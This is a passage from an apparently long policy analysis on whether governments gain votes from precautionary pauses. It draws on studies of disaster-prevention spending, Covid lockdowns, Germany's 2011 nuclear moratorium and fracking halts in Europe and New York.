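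Flood defenses last longer than four years, so the full value is higher. The calculation assumes that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that defenses lose 6% of their value a year. Over four years these come to about 17% and 26%, so the saving in each cycle is worth 1 / (1.17 × 1.26), or 0.68, of the saving in the cycle before. Discounting the first cycle's saving as well, the total is

$7.37 × (0.68 + 0.46 + 0.31 + …) ≈ $15

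Other researchers and officials widely quote the $15 figure, but it is rough. The 0.105 estimate has a standard error of 0.042, which puts the 95% confidence interval for the dollar figure at about $3 to $27. The figure is also an average, so if the government already funds its most urgent projects, the next one will save less. Even at the bottom of the range, preparedness saves more than it costs.

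A governor can cite the result of this calculation to defend a flood wall, but nobody can do the calculation for a pause on a new technology, because it requires a long record of damage in places that took more precautions and places that took fewer.

### Asking voters directly

Martin Gilens, Tali Mendelberg and Nicholas Short objected that election returns can't show what voters want, so they surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. They registered their main hypotheses in advance. The respondents came from an online panel rather than a random sample, though the researchers weighted the answers to match the population.

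When asked which the government should prioritize, 69% of respondents chose prevention and 20% chose relief. Clear majorities of Republicans, Trump voters and people with little trust in government also put prevention first. Support for spending more was weaker, at close to half in those groups, when respondents were reminded that it might mean higher taxes.

Survey answers can be shallow, so the researchers checked for this in several ways. Before mentioning prevention, they asked people to write down what came to mind about disaster spending. About 30% brought up prevention and 33% relief. They also gave respondents nine reasons to put prevention first and ten to put relief first, in random order. Support for putting prevention first, on a 0-to-1 scale, was 0.80 among people who had read only the reasons for it and 0.72 among people who had also read the reasons for relief. Respondents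 did not find the argument that prevention money is open to corruption very persuasive, which fits poorly with Gailmard and Patty's theory that voters suspect the motives of politicians who spend on prevention. However, people may not know or admit their own reasons.

The part most relevant to political credit is an experiment about a governor seeking re-election. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to imagine that they had or had not voted for this governor last time. Each respondent then rated four versions of the governor: one who had raised spending on prevention, one who had not, one who had raised spending on relief and one who had not. The governors who spent more had "increased taxes and cut other government programs to pay for it."

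Spending more on prevention raised the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose 9.9 percentage points with more prevention spending and 1.5 with more relief spending. Every respondent saw all four versions, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing, but the result held when the researchers counted only the first version each person rated.

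To test whether people vote the way they answer surveys, Gilens and colleagues looked up state ballot measures on disaster prevention from 1990 to 2022. Of the 12 they found, legislatures had put 11 on general-election ballots. Voters approved nine of those 11 (82%), compared with 75% of all measures that legislatures put on general-election ballots over a similar period. One more defeat would have erased the difference. A poll two weeks before the vote on a 2006 California flood-protection measure found 59.6% of people with an opinion in favor, and 64.3% of voters supported it.

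These votes are good evidence that the public will pay for prevention when asked, but not that politicians gain from it. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), the university's account of the research, presents the referendums as confirming that Americans vote for candidates who prioritize prevention, but a ballot measure has no candidate on it. The California vote also came a year after Katrina. Experts had called the state's levees a "ticking time bomb" in January 2005, before the hurricane, but according to Healy and Malhotra large-scale action followed only afterwards, so here too a disaster elsewhere prompted the action.

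### Why the two studies differ

The simplest explanation, which Gilens and colleagues favor, is that voters rarely hear about preparedness spending. Everyone in their governor experiment knew what the governor had done because the researchers told them. In a real election, a public that likes prevention but rarely hears about it could still produce the flat relationship between preparedness spending and votes that Healy and Malhotra found.

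Their result on community relief is harder to explain this way. Grants for clearing debris won no votes, even though they follow disasters that everybody has heard of. Perhaps residents don't know that the federal government pays for the cleanup. If they do know, it looks as though voters were rewarding money they received themselves, and better publicity for preparedness would not have changed much.

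The experiment also gave respondents only two facts, the governor's disaster spending and how they themselves had supposedly voted. Real voters have the governor's party, grocery prices and the opponent's advertising to consider as well. The 9.9 points are therefore best treated as a rough upper limit, which a politician would approach only if the campaign were about little else. New York's campaign was not like that, since very few voters ranked data centers first.

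A moratorium probably falls somewhere between the cases in the two studies. Voters can notice it much more easily than a flood-control grant, and a governor can put it in an advertisement, but nobody votes on it in isolation.

Regulation may also be harder to sell to voters than spending. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini, in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that members of Congress whose districts a hurricane had hit were more likely to support stricter environmental regulation in the following year. The change lasted, and these members did worse in later elections. It happened mainly among members in safe seats, which suggests that members at more risk of losing their seats avoided it. The link between the regulation and the lost votes is a correlation, and something else about these members may have put voters off. But an environmental rule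 imposes costs on companies and their workers, as a pause does and a flood wall mostly doesn't. This makes the study more relevant to a technology pause than the spending studies are, and it suggests that a pause would lose votes.

### What information changes, and what politicians assume

If ignorance holds back support for prevention, telling people how well it works should raise support. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, tested this by asking 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. A randomly chosen third first read that better preparation could have cut the cost of Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. Among people given no information about how well preparedness works, the median share for preparedness was 48%. Reading about Katrina raised the average amount for preparedness by about $5 million, from about $44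 million.

That is a small response to a claim that spending in advance could have prevented 93% of the damage from the country's best-known hurricane. The effect was similar among Republicans and Democrats, and among people who had and had not lived through disasters. Having lived through a disaster did not make people more willing to pay for preparedness in the first place, but people who described themselves as more patient gave more.

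Price had a modest effect too. Bechtel and Mannino described a proposed local dam that would save about $20 million when the river flooded, and randomly set its cost at $2 million, $8 million or $14 million. On a scale with a maximum of 100, average support was 63 at $14 million and less than five points higher at $2 million. This may be encouraging for governments that want to take costly precautions, although respondents didn't have to pay for the dam.

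Researchers disagree about how to read the 48%. Bechtel and Mannino, who set out to explain opposition to long-term investment, stress that it is significantly below half. Gilens and colleagues read it as mass support because it is far above the share that the government spends on prevention. Bechtel and Mannino report that the federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, which puts preparedness at about 3% of the total. Both readings can be right, but someone with no opinion would probably also choose an even split, so the 48% is weak evidence of how strongly people feel.

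Politicians seem to underestimate how much voters care about prevention. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public for *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*. The public was about equally interested in preparedness and relief. The legislators were open to spending more on preparedness, but said they were less responsive to attentive voters' wishes on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the research, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically assume the public cares more about relief.

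Such a belief could sustain itself, because a legislator who expects no reward for prevention won't advertise it, voters won't hear about it, and the next election will seem to confirm the belief. It is less clear that politicians underrate the appeal of pausing a technology. The polling on data centers was public before Governor Hochul acted, so she could have read it. According to Georgia Tech, Short thinks a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project has support from both parties, and officials explain that it is needed to avoid catastrophic losses. A pause that the other party opposes doesn't meet the second condition, and officials would have trouble meeting the third if the danger is unproven.

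### Covid lockdowns

Lockdowns were far more visible and expensive than any flood wall. They are also the best-measured case of a government stopping ordinary activity for safety.

*The effect of COVID-19 lockdowns on political support* (Bol, Giani and colleagues, 2020) uses a survey that happened to be running in 15 Western European countries in March 2020, with about 1,000 people in each. Seven of these countries began a national lockdown during the survey: Austria, Denmark, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Kingdom. The survey firm sent invitations in batches, so some people answered before their country's lockdown began and others after. The two groups were similar in age, education and political ideology, so the researchers could treat the date each person answered as close to random.

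People who answered after the lockdown began were 4.1 to 4.3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the party of the prime minister or president. For all governing parties together, the rise was about 6 points. Trust in government and satisfaction with democracy each rose by about 3% of the answer scale. Closing schools or workplaces, which was less drastic, had no such effect. A rise of four points is more than ten times the gain in the invented example of a data-center pause, and enough to decide many elections.

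Bol and colleagues concluded that citizens had understood that lockdowns were necessary and rewarded the governments responsible. But Schraff (2021), in *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, used a Dutch household survey from the same month and found that trust was already rising before the lockdown. This earlier trend produced the lockdown's apparent effect. He attributed the rise to fear, arguing that as cases multiplied, anxious people stopped judging institutions on their usual merits and rallied around the existing ones.

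Fear and lockdowns arrived together, so their effects on support for the government are hard to separate. Suppose that support rose by 0.3 points a day throughout March for reasons unrelated to policy. If the people surveyed after a lockdown answered two weeks later, on average, than those surveyed before it, a simple comparison would show a gain of 4.2 points even if the lockdown had no effect. To account for this, Bol and colleagues controlled for the number of deaths and for a steady trend over time, and neither explained the rise. They also assigned countries random lockdown dates a thousand times and almost always found no effect. But if fear climbed steeply in the same few days in which governments were locking down and then leveled off, a straight-line trend would miss part of the climb, and the estimated effect of the lockdown would include some of the support that fear produced.

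Other evidence suggests that fear explains at least part of the effect. Morisi, Cloléry and colleagues (2024), in *How COVID-19 affects voting for incumbents*, studied the French municipal elections of 2020 and found that incumbents of both left and right gained votes in the areas the virus had hit hardest. Voters had little reason to credit those officials, since nobody had foreseen the virus. Hegewald and Schraff, in *Who rallies around the flag?*, followed the same Dutch people before and during the first wave and found that trust rose most among the old, who had the most to fear from the disease. But a general rise in fear should also have raised support around the dates when schools closed, and it didn't. The lockdown effect is probably a mixture of fear and other causes, which the European survey can't separate.

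The gain also didn't last everywhere. In New Zealand, people who had voted for the opposition National party became more favorable to the governing Labour party as soon as the government announced its strictest lockdown in March 2020. According to *Political attitude change over time following COVID-19 lockdown*, their support for Labour returned to its old level after about 29 days, and their satisfaction with the government after about 60. Labour's own voters stayed more satisfied for the full five months of the study, but most of them were going to vote Labour anyway. A politician who pauses something to win over the other side's voters therefore has a reason to do it just before an election instead of a year ahead.

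Trust in political institutions in Germany surged in the first year of the pandemic and then fell considerably, according to repeated surveys of the same people reported in the University of Oldenburg's *How the COVID-19 pandemic has affected political trust*. The initial rise was not universal. Satisfaction with the government's handling of the virus was very high in Australia and New Zealand but generally low in Brazil and Poland, according to *'Citizens' Attitudes Under Covid19', a cross-country panel survey of public opinion*, which covered 11 democracies.

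Evidence from actual elections is more limited. *Pandemic Politics IV* (2021), a post on the analyst's blog Armarium Interreta, found that incumbent governments got no swing in their favor on average in elections during the pandemic. It adds that these governments might have done worse without the pandemic, so they may still have benefited from it. Later results are also hard to attribute to lockdowns, because by then voters were judging everything else that had happened during the pandemic as well.

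### From disasters to technologies

The lockdown results may apply only partly to technology pauses. Both are halts that a government orders despite visible drawbacks. But people were already dying of Covid when governments acted, and everyone knew what an infectious disease was, whereas the harm from a paused technology is still unproven. If Schraff is right that fear raised support, a government that pauses a technology few people fear should expect little such gain. If Bol and colleagues are right that voters reward a measure they understand to be necessary, the government has to convince them that the pause is necessary without daily death counts as evidence.

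The costs of lockdowns also fell on almost everyone at once, whereas a data-center moratorium targets an industry that can organize against it. That opposition may not make a pause less popular overall, since Bechtel and Mannino's dam study suggests that even a large stated cost reduces support only slightly. But voters will hear about the cost from an industry with a strong reason to keep mentioning it.

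All seven governments in the European study locked down between March 13 and March 24, so voters had little chance to compare their own country with similar ones that had stayed open. As Fishman and Klunover's model implies, this made locking down safer for those governments than pausing a technology is for a state that acts alone.

The attitude behind the survey results might carry over to new technologies more easily. Short suspects that people support disaster prevention because they grew up hearing that an ounce of prevention is worth a pound of cure, and that they don't need to know the economics. The proverb applies to a new technology as easily as to floods. But the respondents who preferred disaster prevention already knew that floods happen, while the main dispute over a new technology is usually whether the danger is real.

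None of these studies varied a candidate's position on pausing a technology. The governor experiment by Gilens and colleagues is the closest, and adapting it would be simple. Half of the respondents would read that a governor had halted data-center construction for a year, with stated losses in jobs and tax revenue, and the other half would read that the governor had let construction continue. Some in each group would also read an opponent's reply, because a real governor who pauses a technology will face opposition.

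## Germany's nuclear moratorium of 2011

In March 2011, thirteen days before an important state election, the German chancellor, Angela Merkel, announced a three-month pause in her government's nuclear policy. Her government had strongly supported nuclear power until then. Her party lost the election, but the loss doesn't show that the pause failed, because the party might have lost more votes without it. Two political scientists have estimated how many votes it would have lost if the government had kept its earlier policy.

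### From extension to phase-out

A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had enacted a phase-out of nuclear power in 2001, with the last reactors due to close in about 2021. In October 2010 Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats (the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU) and the smaller, pro-business Free Democrats abandoned that plan and allowed reactors to run until as late as 2035.

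*Avoiding vote loss by changing policy positions* (Meyer and Schoen, 2015) gives the dates of the reversal. The Fukushima disaster in Japan began on March 11, 2011. On March 14 the government announced the moratorium, and the next day it took the seven oldest of Germany's 17 reactors off the grid. On March 27 the Christian Democrats lost Baden-Württemberg, a rich southwestern state that they had governed for 58 years. On April 15 Merkel announced that she would prepare phase-out laws, and on June 30 parliament voted to close the seven reactors permanently and the rest by 2022.

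In the federal government's weekly video interview, Bundesregierung's *Video-Podcast der Bundeskanzlerin #15/11* (2011), Merkel said the moratorium was meant to let a commission of reactor experts check every plant, the older ones most thoroughly. The commission expected to finish by mid-May. She didn't want a longer pause because the operators needed to know whether they could keep their plants running. She said the final decision would rest on the commission's results. But she had announced the phase-out laws a month before those results were due, so the results can't have persuaded her to give up nuclear power sooner.

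### Safety, votes or both

The most direct evidence of an electoral motive comes from the economy minister, Rainer Brüderle, a Free Democrat. On the day of the announcement, he spoke to the Federation of German Industry (BDI), the main industrial lobby. According to the minutes, he explained the moratorium by saying that politicians were under pressure from the coming state elections and that their decisions were therefore not always very rational. DW's *Energy vs. Elections* (2011) reports that the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung published an extract from the minutes ten days later, three days before the Baden-Württemberg vote.

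Brüderle told parliament that the minutes were wrong, and the BDI's chief executive, Werner Schnappauf, agreed. However, a member of the BDI's executive committee told the newspaper that Brüderle had used those phrases and that the minutes had shortened them but reported them correctly, according to The Local.

Even if the minutes are accurate, they are weak evidence of Merkel's own reasons. Brüderle belonged to a different party, and he was talking to people whom the pause would hurt. Arab News' *German minister denies nuclear U-turn comments* notes that the chief executives of RWE and E.ON, two of the largest reactor operators, were in the room. Brüderle went on to defend nuclear power to them. If he wanted to reassure them, he had a reason to say that the decision was only about an election.

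Merkel said that she had always supported nuclear power, but that Fukushima had changed her mind by showing that even a highly developed industrial country could fail to foresee what might happen to a plant. German reactors don't face tsunamis, but the accident was still relevant to them if it revealed something about how well engineers predict rare disasters anywhere. The commission's questions also covered dangers that could arise in Germany but not in Japan.

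Two days after the government announced the moratorium, *Germany's reaction to the accident at the nuclear power plant in Japan* (2011), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, judged that the government still believed in nuclear power.

Merkel's decisions after the state elections of March 27 suggest that the moratorium was more than a campaign stunt. She could have let it expire in June and restarted the reactors, but she made the closures permanent and extended them to the whole industry. She may have really changed her mind, or she may have wanted to get rid of a losing issue before the federal election due in 2013. Meyer and Schoen, who studied the effect of the reversal on votes, say they can't tell which was her motive.

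In national telephone polls, 72% of respondents in May and 66% in June thought the government's change of policy was not credible. About 60% of Christian Democrat supporters found it credible, compared with about 12% of opposition supporters.

### The Baden-Württemberg election

On election night, Associated Press reporter Juergen Baetz wrote in *German Chancellor Angela Merkel Suffers Historic Defeat* (Baetz 2011) that the vote had "amounted to a referendum on the party's stance on nuclear power." *Die baden-württembergische Landtagswahl vom 27. März 2011* (Gabriel and Kornelius 2011), the most detailed study of the election, provides considerable support for that view. When respondents could name up to two of the state's most important problems, 41% named nuclear power. The next most common answer, at 29%, was Stuttgart 21, a plan to rebuild the state capital's main railway station. About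 52% wanted Germany's reactors shut as fast as possible, and only 10% still favored the extension the government had passed five months earlier.

The state's premier, Stefan Mappus, was badly placed to benefit from a pause. He had been among the loudest supporters of the extension and had demanded the dismissal of the federal environment minister, a fellow Christian Democrat, for disagreeing about it. After Fukushima he had to either break with the chancellor or change his position two weeks before the vote. He changed his position, and 67% of people in the state saw this as an electoral maneuver.

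The Greens won 24.2% of the vote, up from 11.7% in 2006, and with the Social Democrats they formed the first German state government led by a Green, Winfried Kretschmann. Their gain illustrates issue ownership. The Social Democrats also wanted to leave nuclear power as quickly as possible, but their share fell by two points to 23.1%, their worst result in the state until then. Respondents considered the Greens far more competent on nuclear power than either of the big parties. Voters who cared about the issue seem to have preferred the Greens, who had opposed nuclear power since the party's founding, to the Christian Democrats, who had just changed their position, and the Social Democrats, who shared the Greens' position.

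Most pollsters, however, already had the Greens above 20% before the Fukushima accident, so the accident did not create their support. They had led the opposition to the Stuttgart station project, over which the Social Democrats were divided, and police had turned water cannon on its opponents the previous September. Mappus was also one of only two heads of a state government in more than three decades whom voters rated negatively just before a state election. Gabriel and Kornelius trace his government's defeat to developments that began after the 2006 election.

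The election was close enough that almost any of these factors could have decided it. The Greens and Social Democrats together won 71 of 138 seats and the outgoing coalition won 67, according to Infratest dimap's *WahlREPORT Baden-Württemberg 2011* (2011). The two camps were three percentage points apart in the vote, so a shift of about a point and a half from one to the other would have closed the gap.

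The Christian Democrats also kept most of their voters, but their opponents turned out in much larger numbers. The party received 195,000 more votes than in 2006, and its share fell by five points only because turnout rose from 53% to 66%. Among people who felt closest to the party, 77% intended to vote for it, up from 66% five years earlier.

### Votes kept, not votes won

Meyer and Schoen found the same pattern nationally and tried to quantify it. They used online surveys of about 1,000 people each, taken between 2009 and autumn 2011, in which respondents placed themselves and each party on a scale from −5 (shut all nuclear plants immediately) to +5 (build more).

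Christian Democrat supporters turned against nuclear power more sharply than any other group. On a scale where positive numbers indicate support for nuclear power, their average fell from +1.46 in the summer of 2010 to −1.34 in the days after the accident. If the party had kept its pro-nuclear position, it would have been at odds with its own voters. Its supporters noticed the reversal, placing the party at +2.27 in 2010 but at −0.46 in May and June of 2011. Green supporters still placed it on the pro-nuclear side, a further sign that the reversal persuaded few people outside the party.

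Meyer and Schoen then estimated how strongly the distance between a voter and a party on this scale affected the vote, holding constant the voter's usual party loyalty and left-right position. They used the result to predict how Christian Democrat supporters would have voted if they had still seen the parties as they did in 2010. The model leaves out the Free Democrats, who had too few supporters in the surveys to analyze.

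| Survey in 2011 | Christian Democrat supporters predicted to vote for the party | Prediction if they still saw the parties as in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| March | 92.9% | 82.1% |
| May–June | 84.7% | 75.3% |
| August–September | 87.3% | 73.4% |

Without the reversal, 9 to 14% of the party's core supporters would have left, most often for the Greens. Meyer and Schoen convert this into a loss of one to two percent of all vote intentions. That may be low, since Christian Democrat supporters made up about a fifth of the people surveyed, and 9 to 14% of a fifth is two to three points. Meyer and Schoen found no sign that the reversal attracted supporters of other parties. Under the voting rule given earlier, credit for acting was close to zero, but pausing still helped the party because refusing would have lost it more votes. Comparing the party's support before and after Fukushima would not have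 revealed this avoided loss.

This estimate describes something that never happened, and it could be too low or too high. The opposition would surely have campaigned hard on nuclear power if the government had kept its policy, which would make the estimate too low. It would be too high if some Christian Democrats turned against nuclear power because Merkel did, since she might have kept them on her side by standing firm. Meyer and Schoen can't rule that out, because they surveyed different people each time. They point out, though, that in March the party's supporters were already more hostile to nuclear power than they believed the party to be, so at least part of the change came from the voters. The March figures also rest on only 213 respondents.

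Comparing countries gives only a rough check on the moratorium's political effects. *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2014, revised 2015) studied reactions to Fukushima in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The accident made Germans more worried about the environment, and more of them described themselves as very averse to risk. Support for the Greens rose significantly across Germany. In Switzerland and the United Kingdom, where governments did nothing as drastic as Germany's shutdown of seven reactors within days, it rose only among people who lived close to a nuclear plant.

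This may be a warning that a pause helps the party that had long asked for it, because a government that suddenly shuts its reactors seems to admit that its opponents were right. But Germany also had a stronger Green party and a months-old quarrel over the extension, and three countries are too few to separate these explanations. The study suggests that the shutdown calmed people, as environmental worry in Germany fell again after the government acted, particularly among women, Green supporters and people living near the oldest reactors. Green supporters were unlikely to vote for Merkel in return, but less frightened voters have less reason to base their vote on nuclear power.

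By the 2013 federal election, nuclear power was no longer a campaign issue, and Meyer and Schoen found that opinions about it no longer affected how people voted. Merkel's party won easily, while the Free Democrats, who had made the same reversal as part of her government, fell below the 5% threshold and lost all their seats. The phase-out can hardly explain both results, but it probably did remove a subject on which the Greens would otherwise have attacked Merkel.

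### The bill

When an interviewer asked Merkel in April 2011 whether electricity prices would rise, she said consumers would not pay more in the long run, although spending on renewable energy might take place over a shorter period. She added that nobody could give figures until there was an overall plan.

The best-known estimates of the closures' effects come from *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), which used hourly power plant records and a machine-learning model. It found that coal plants and net electricity imports replaced most of the lost nuclear output. It estimated the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from burning fossil fuels.

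An earlier version, the 2019 working paper by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, gave a higher figure of about $12 billion a year, which people still quote although the published range supersedes it. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, repeats the working paper's estimate of 1,100 extra deaths a year. Deaths accounted for over 70% of the $12 billion, or more than $7.6 million per death, so the total depends heavily on the value economists assign to a life.

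Jarvis and colleagues argue that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or the cost of a nuclear accident to conclude that the phase-out was worth it. This argument won't be decisive for someone who thinks that engineers can't estimate such risks, which was roughly Merkel's point about Japan. The 2011 decision also cost less relative to the 2001 plan than relative to the extension, because many of the same reactors would have closed during the 2010s under that plan anyway.

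Politically, it matters more who bore these costs. The people who died early from coal smoke, and their families, could not have known that a reactor would have spared them. Consumers paid higher electricity prices, but their bills didn't list the phase-out as an item. Most electricity producers earned higher profits, according to World Nuclear News' *US study estimates costs of German nuclear phase-out*, so much of the power industry had little reason to complain.

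The reactor operators went to court, and judges found that the 2011 order to shut down the Biblis plant in Hesse was unlawful. *Zur Rolle der Bundesregierung bei der vorübergehenden Abschaltung deutscher Alt-Atomkraftwerke* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2015) records that Green members of parliament were still asking the federal government in 2015 what part it had played in the temporary shutdown. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion to settle their claims over the phase-out. That is less than the lowest estimate of the cost to society in a single year, but it is the only part of the cost that voters could see reported as an exact sum.

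### Who paid politically

Merkel won again in 2017 and left office in 2021 without having lost a federal election as chancellor. The costs of the nuclear phase-out became a serious political subject after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and energy became scarce. By then, a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats was in government. It kept the last three reactors running for a few months past their closing date of December 31, 2022, and shut them in April 2023.

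German opinion has since turned against the closures. In the spring of 2011, more than half of Germans wanted the reactors closed as fast as possible. In March 2026, the pollsters YouGov and the Sinus Institute asked 1,944 people online about the closure of the last plants. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Umfrage*, 53% thought it had been wrong and 40% thought it right. The two questions differ, and the later poll came just after a war in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices, as the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen points out. Even in the 2026 poll, only 39% wanted nuclear power to be part of Germany's future electricity supply, fewer than wanted solar, wind or hydropower.

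Fear of an accident had faded too. In the same poll, 70% had little or no worry about a serious accident at a nuclear plant in Europe. Fishman and Klunover's model would predict some regret under these conditions. Other European countries kept their reactors running, so Germans had fifteen years to see that no serious accident happened there. Voters who judge by results will tend to conclude that the risk was small, though the lack of accidents doesn't prove it.

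The Christian Democrats have turned against their own decision. In January 2026 Friedrich Merz, who leads the party and became chancellor in 2025, called the phase-out "a serious strategic mistake," according to Brussels Signal's *Germany's shut down of nuclear plants a 'huge mistake', says Merz* (2026). He took fairly little political risk in saying so, because the chancellor responsible had retired and closing the reactors was more central to the Greens' identity than to his own party's.

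The Greens don't seem to have lost much support either, at least in the state where they gained most. On March 8, 2026, they came first in Baden-Württemberg's election with 30.2% of the vote to the Christian Democrats' 29.7%. Their share had fallen by 2.4 points since the previous election, a small drop after fifteen years of governing the state, and one that could have many causes.

Voters angry about the phase-out would find it hard to know whom to punish. Social Democrats and Greens passed the first phase-out, Christian Democrats and Free Democrats passed the second, and a government of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats closed the last plants. Mayhew's condition that voters must believe a particular politician produced a benefit before they give credit for it also applies to blame. When every major party has helped to carry out a pause, voters have few ways to vote against it.

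The argument continued in 2026. In April Jens Spahn, who leads the Christian Democrats in parliament, said he was open to discussing a restart of closed reactors, and in June a group of former plant managers and nuclear experts wrote to the government that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Merz has not taken up the idea, saying that a return to nuclear power would not provide cheaper energy in the short term. His party can therefore blame the phase-out for high prices without risking votes by trying to reverse it.

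## Shale gas and genetically modified crops: comparing governments that paused with those that did not

Meyer and Schoen could only estimate how many votes Merkel would have lost by keeping Germany's reactors open, because they could not observe a Germany that kept them open. Shale gas and genetically modified (GM) crops offer a better comparison. Around 2010, companies wanted to drill for shale gas in many European countries and American states. They all planned to use hydraulic fracturing (fracking), which pumps water into rock at high pressure to crack it and release the gas. Some governments banned fracking, some paused it, and others gave the industry tax breaks. GM crops reached world markets in 1996, and the United States and the European Union took nearly opposite approaches to the same seeds.

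When governments respond differently to the same technology, the technology alone can't explain the difference, so researchers can look for what the governments that paused had in common. They can also study places that allowed the technology, which helps to show what the others gave up by pausing. They have learned less from these comparisons about what voters did afterwards, because most research on these two technologies is about why governments paused.

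### What the restricting countries had in common

Van de Graaf, Haesebrouck and Debaere (2018), in *Fractured politics?*, compared how 16 EU countries regulated shale gas. They tested six possible explanations for the differences: energy security, economic competitiveness, the parties in government, public opinion, the division of power between levels of government, and democratic tradition.

Sixteen countries are too few to test six explanations with ordinary statistics and too many to compare through individual case studies, so the researchers used qualitative comparative analysis. *The origins, development, and application of Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Marx, Rihoux and Ragin 2013) dates the method to 1987. It treats each case as a combination of conditions and looks for conditions that are necessary or sufficient for an outcome (Rihoux 2016). A condition is sufficient if all the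 countries that have it restrict fracking, and necessary if all the countries that restrict fracking have it. Researchers usually tolerate a few exceptions.

Suppose there are eight countries, one for each combination of three yes-or-no conditions: a worried public, a Green party in government, and regions that can refuse permits. All four countries with a worried public restrict fracking, so public worry is sufficient for a restriction. Of the other four, only the country with both a Green party in government and regions that can refuse permits restricts fracking. Public worry is therefore not necessary, but without it a restriction requires both of the other conditions.

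Van de Graaf and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. High public concern was sufficient for restrictive regulation. Energy security and democratic tradition had no effect, and the other conditions mattered only in combination. The energy security result is surprising, because a country that depends on foreign gas gives up more by refusing to look for its own.

Bulgaria and Poland both depended on Russian energy, yet Bulgaria banned shale gas while Poland promoted it. In *The Power of Policy Regimes*, Goldthau and LaBelle (2016) attribute the difference to the strength of each country's "policy regime", roughly the ideas, interests and institutions that support a policy. They base this on a large set of interviews.

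The analysis covers only 16 countries, but its six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways. At least 48 combinations therefore had no country, and the data cannot show what a country with one of them would have done. Public concern may also be partly a result of government policy. In Scotland, where the government had opposed fracking for more than four years, 60% of people were against it in September 2019, compared with 44% in the United Kingdom as a whole. This may be because Scots were more hostile to begin with or because their government persuaded them.

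The finding also makes political credit harder to measure, because it raises the selection problem again. The ideal comparison would be between two governments with equally worried publics, one that paused and one that refused. If public concern was enough to produce a restriction, few or no governments with worried publics refused.

### Halts before and after elections

If governments pause technologies to win votes, halts should tend to come shortly before elections. The best-known halts to fracking don't follow a clear pattern:

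| Government | Halt | Nearest election | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | May 2011, after tremors in Lancashire | General election four years later | Ministers lifted it in December 2012 |
| France | Law of July 2011 | Presidential election nine months later | The next president kept it |
| New York | Ban announced in December 2014 | Governor's re-election six weeks earlier | Legislators wrote it into state law in 2020 |
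| Scotland | January 2015 | British general election just over three months later, Scottish election in May 2016 | Parliament backed an indefinite moratorium in October 2017 |
| England | November 2019, after stronger tremors | General election six weeks later | Ministers lifted it in September 2022 and restored it in October |

French President Nicolas Sarkozy lost the 2012 election to François Hollande, who also opposed fracking. Voters who disliked fracking therefore had little reason to prefer either candidate on that issue, and Sarkozy's defeat is almost no evidence of whether the ban helped him.

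New York's governor, Andrew Cuomo, let a review of fracking run through his first term. He won re-election in November 2014, and his administration announced a ban the following month, with his health and environment commissioners presenting the reasons. A governor who expected the ban to win many votes would probably have announced it before the election. But the review had already kept drillers out, so Cuomo could please opponents of fracking without making a final decision that would anger its supporters. Weaver's list of ways to avoid blame includes keeping an awkward choice off the agenda, which Cuomo did until after the election. The announcement may also have come in December only because the health review finished then.

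Scotland's moratorium stopped planning permission for a technology that nobody was using there. The governing Scottish National Party won 56 of Scotland's 59 seats in the British general election of May 2015, but it had gained many supporters after the 2014 independence referendum. The moratorium could have contributed only a small part of that victory.

Two companies, Ineos and Reach Coal Seam Gas, later sued the Scottish government over its policy. They lost because the judge found that the policy was neither final nor a legally enforceable ban, according to DrillOrDrop (2019), a news site that covers onshore drilling in Britain. Scottish ministers had therefore been able to oppose fracking publicly for years without passing a law that a company could overturn, which is close to what Mayhew calls position taking.

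### England's two moratoria

England comes closest to a controlled comparison, because it halted fracking twice after the same company, Cuadrilla, caused earthquakes in the same county. In April 2011, Cuadrilla's well at Preese Hall in Lancashire caused a tremor of magnitude 2.3. The government imposed a moratorium at the end of May and lifted it about 18 months later, according to DrillOrDrop's *Fracking moratorium* (2022). In August 2019, a few miles away at Preston New Road, Cuadrilla caused a tremor of magnitude 2.9, which moved the ground about four times as much. The regulator stopped work within hours. On November 2, the government announced a moratorium that would last until there was "compelling new evidence" that fracking was safe.

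The larger tremor is one reason for the tougher response. Several thousand people felt it, and several hundred reported damage to their homes. The regulator had also studied more than 50 earlier tremors at the site and advised that nobody could reliably predict whether fracking would cause earthquakes or how large they would be. The moratorium was therefore both a response to known tremors and a precaution against larger ones.

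Public opinion had changed too. In September 2019, 78% of people in the United Kingdom had heard of fracking, up from 42% in June 2012, according to a survey of 4,201 adults by the government department then responsible for energy (BEIS, 2019). Opposition had risen from 21% in December 2013 to 44%, and support had fallen from 27% to 11%. Opposition had been 35% in June 2019, so nine points of the rise came in the three months that included the August tremor. Among opponents, 48% cited the risk of earthquakes, the highest share since the survey began.

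Another 43% of respondents neither supported nor opposed fracking, and most of them said they didn't know enough about it. The survey had no question about whether fracking would affect people's votes.

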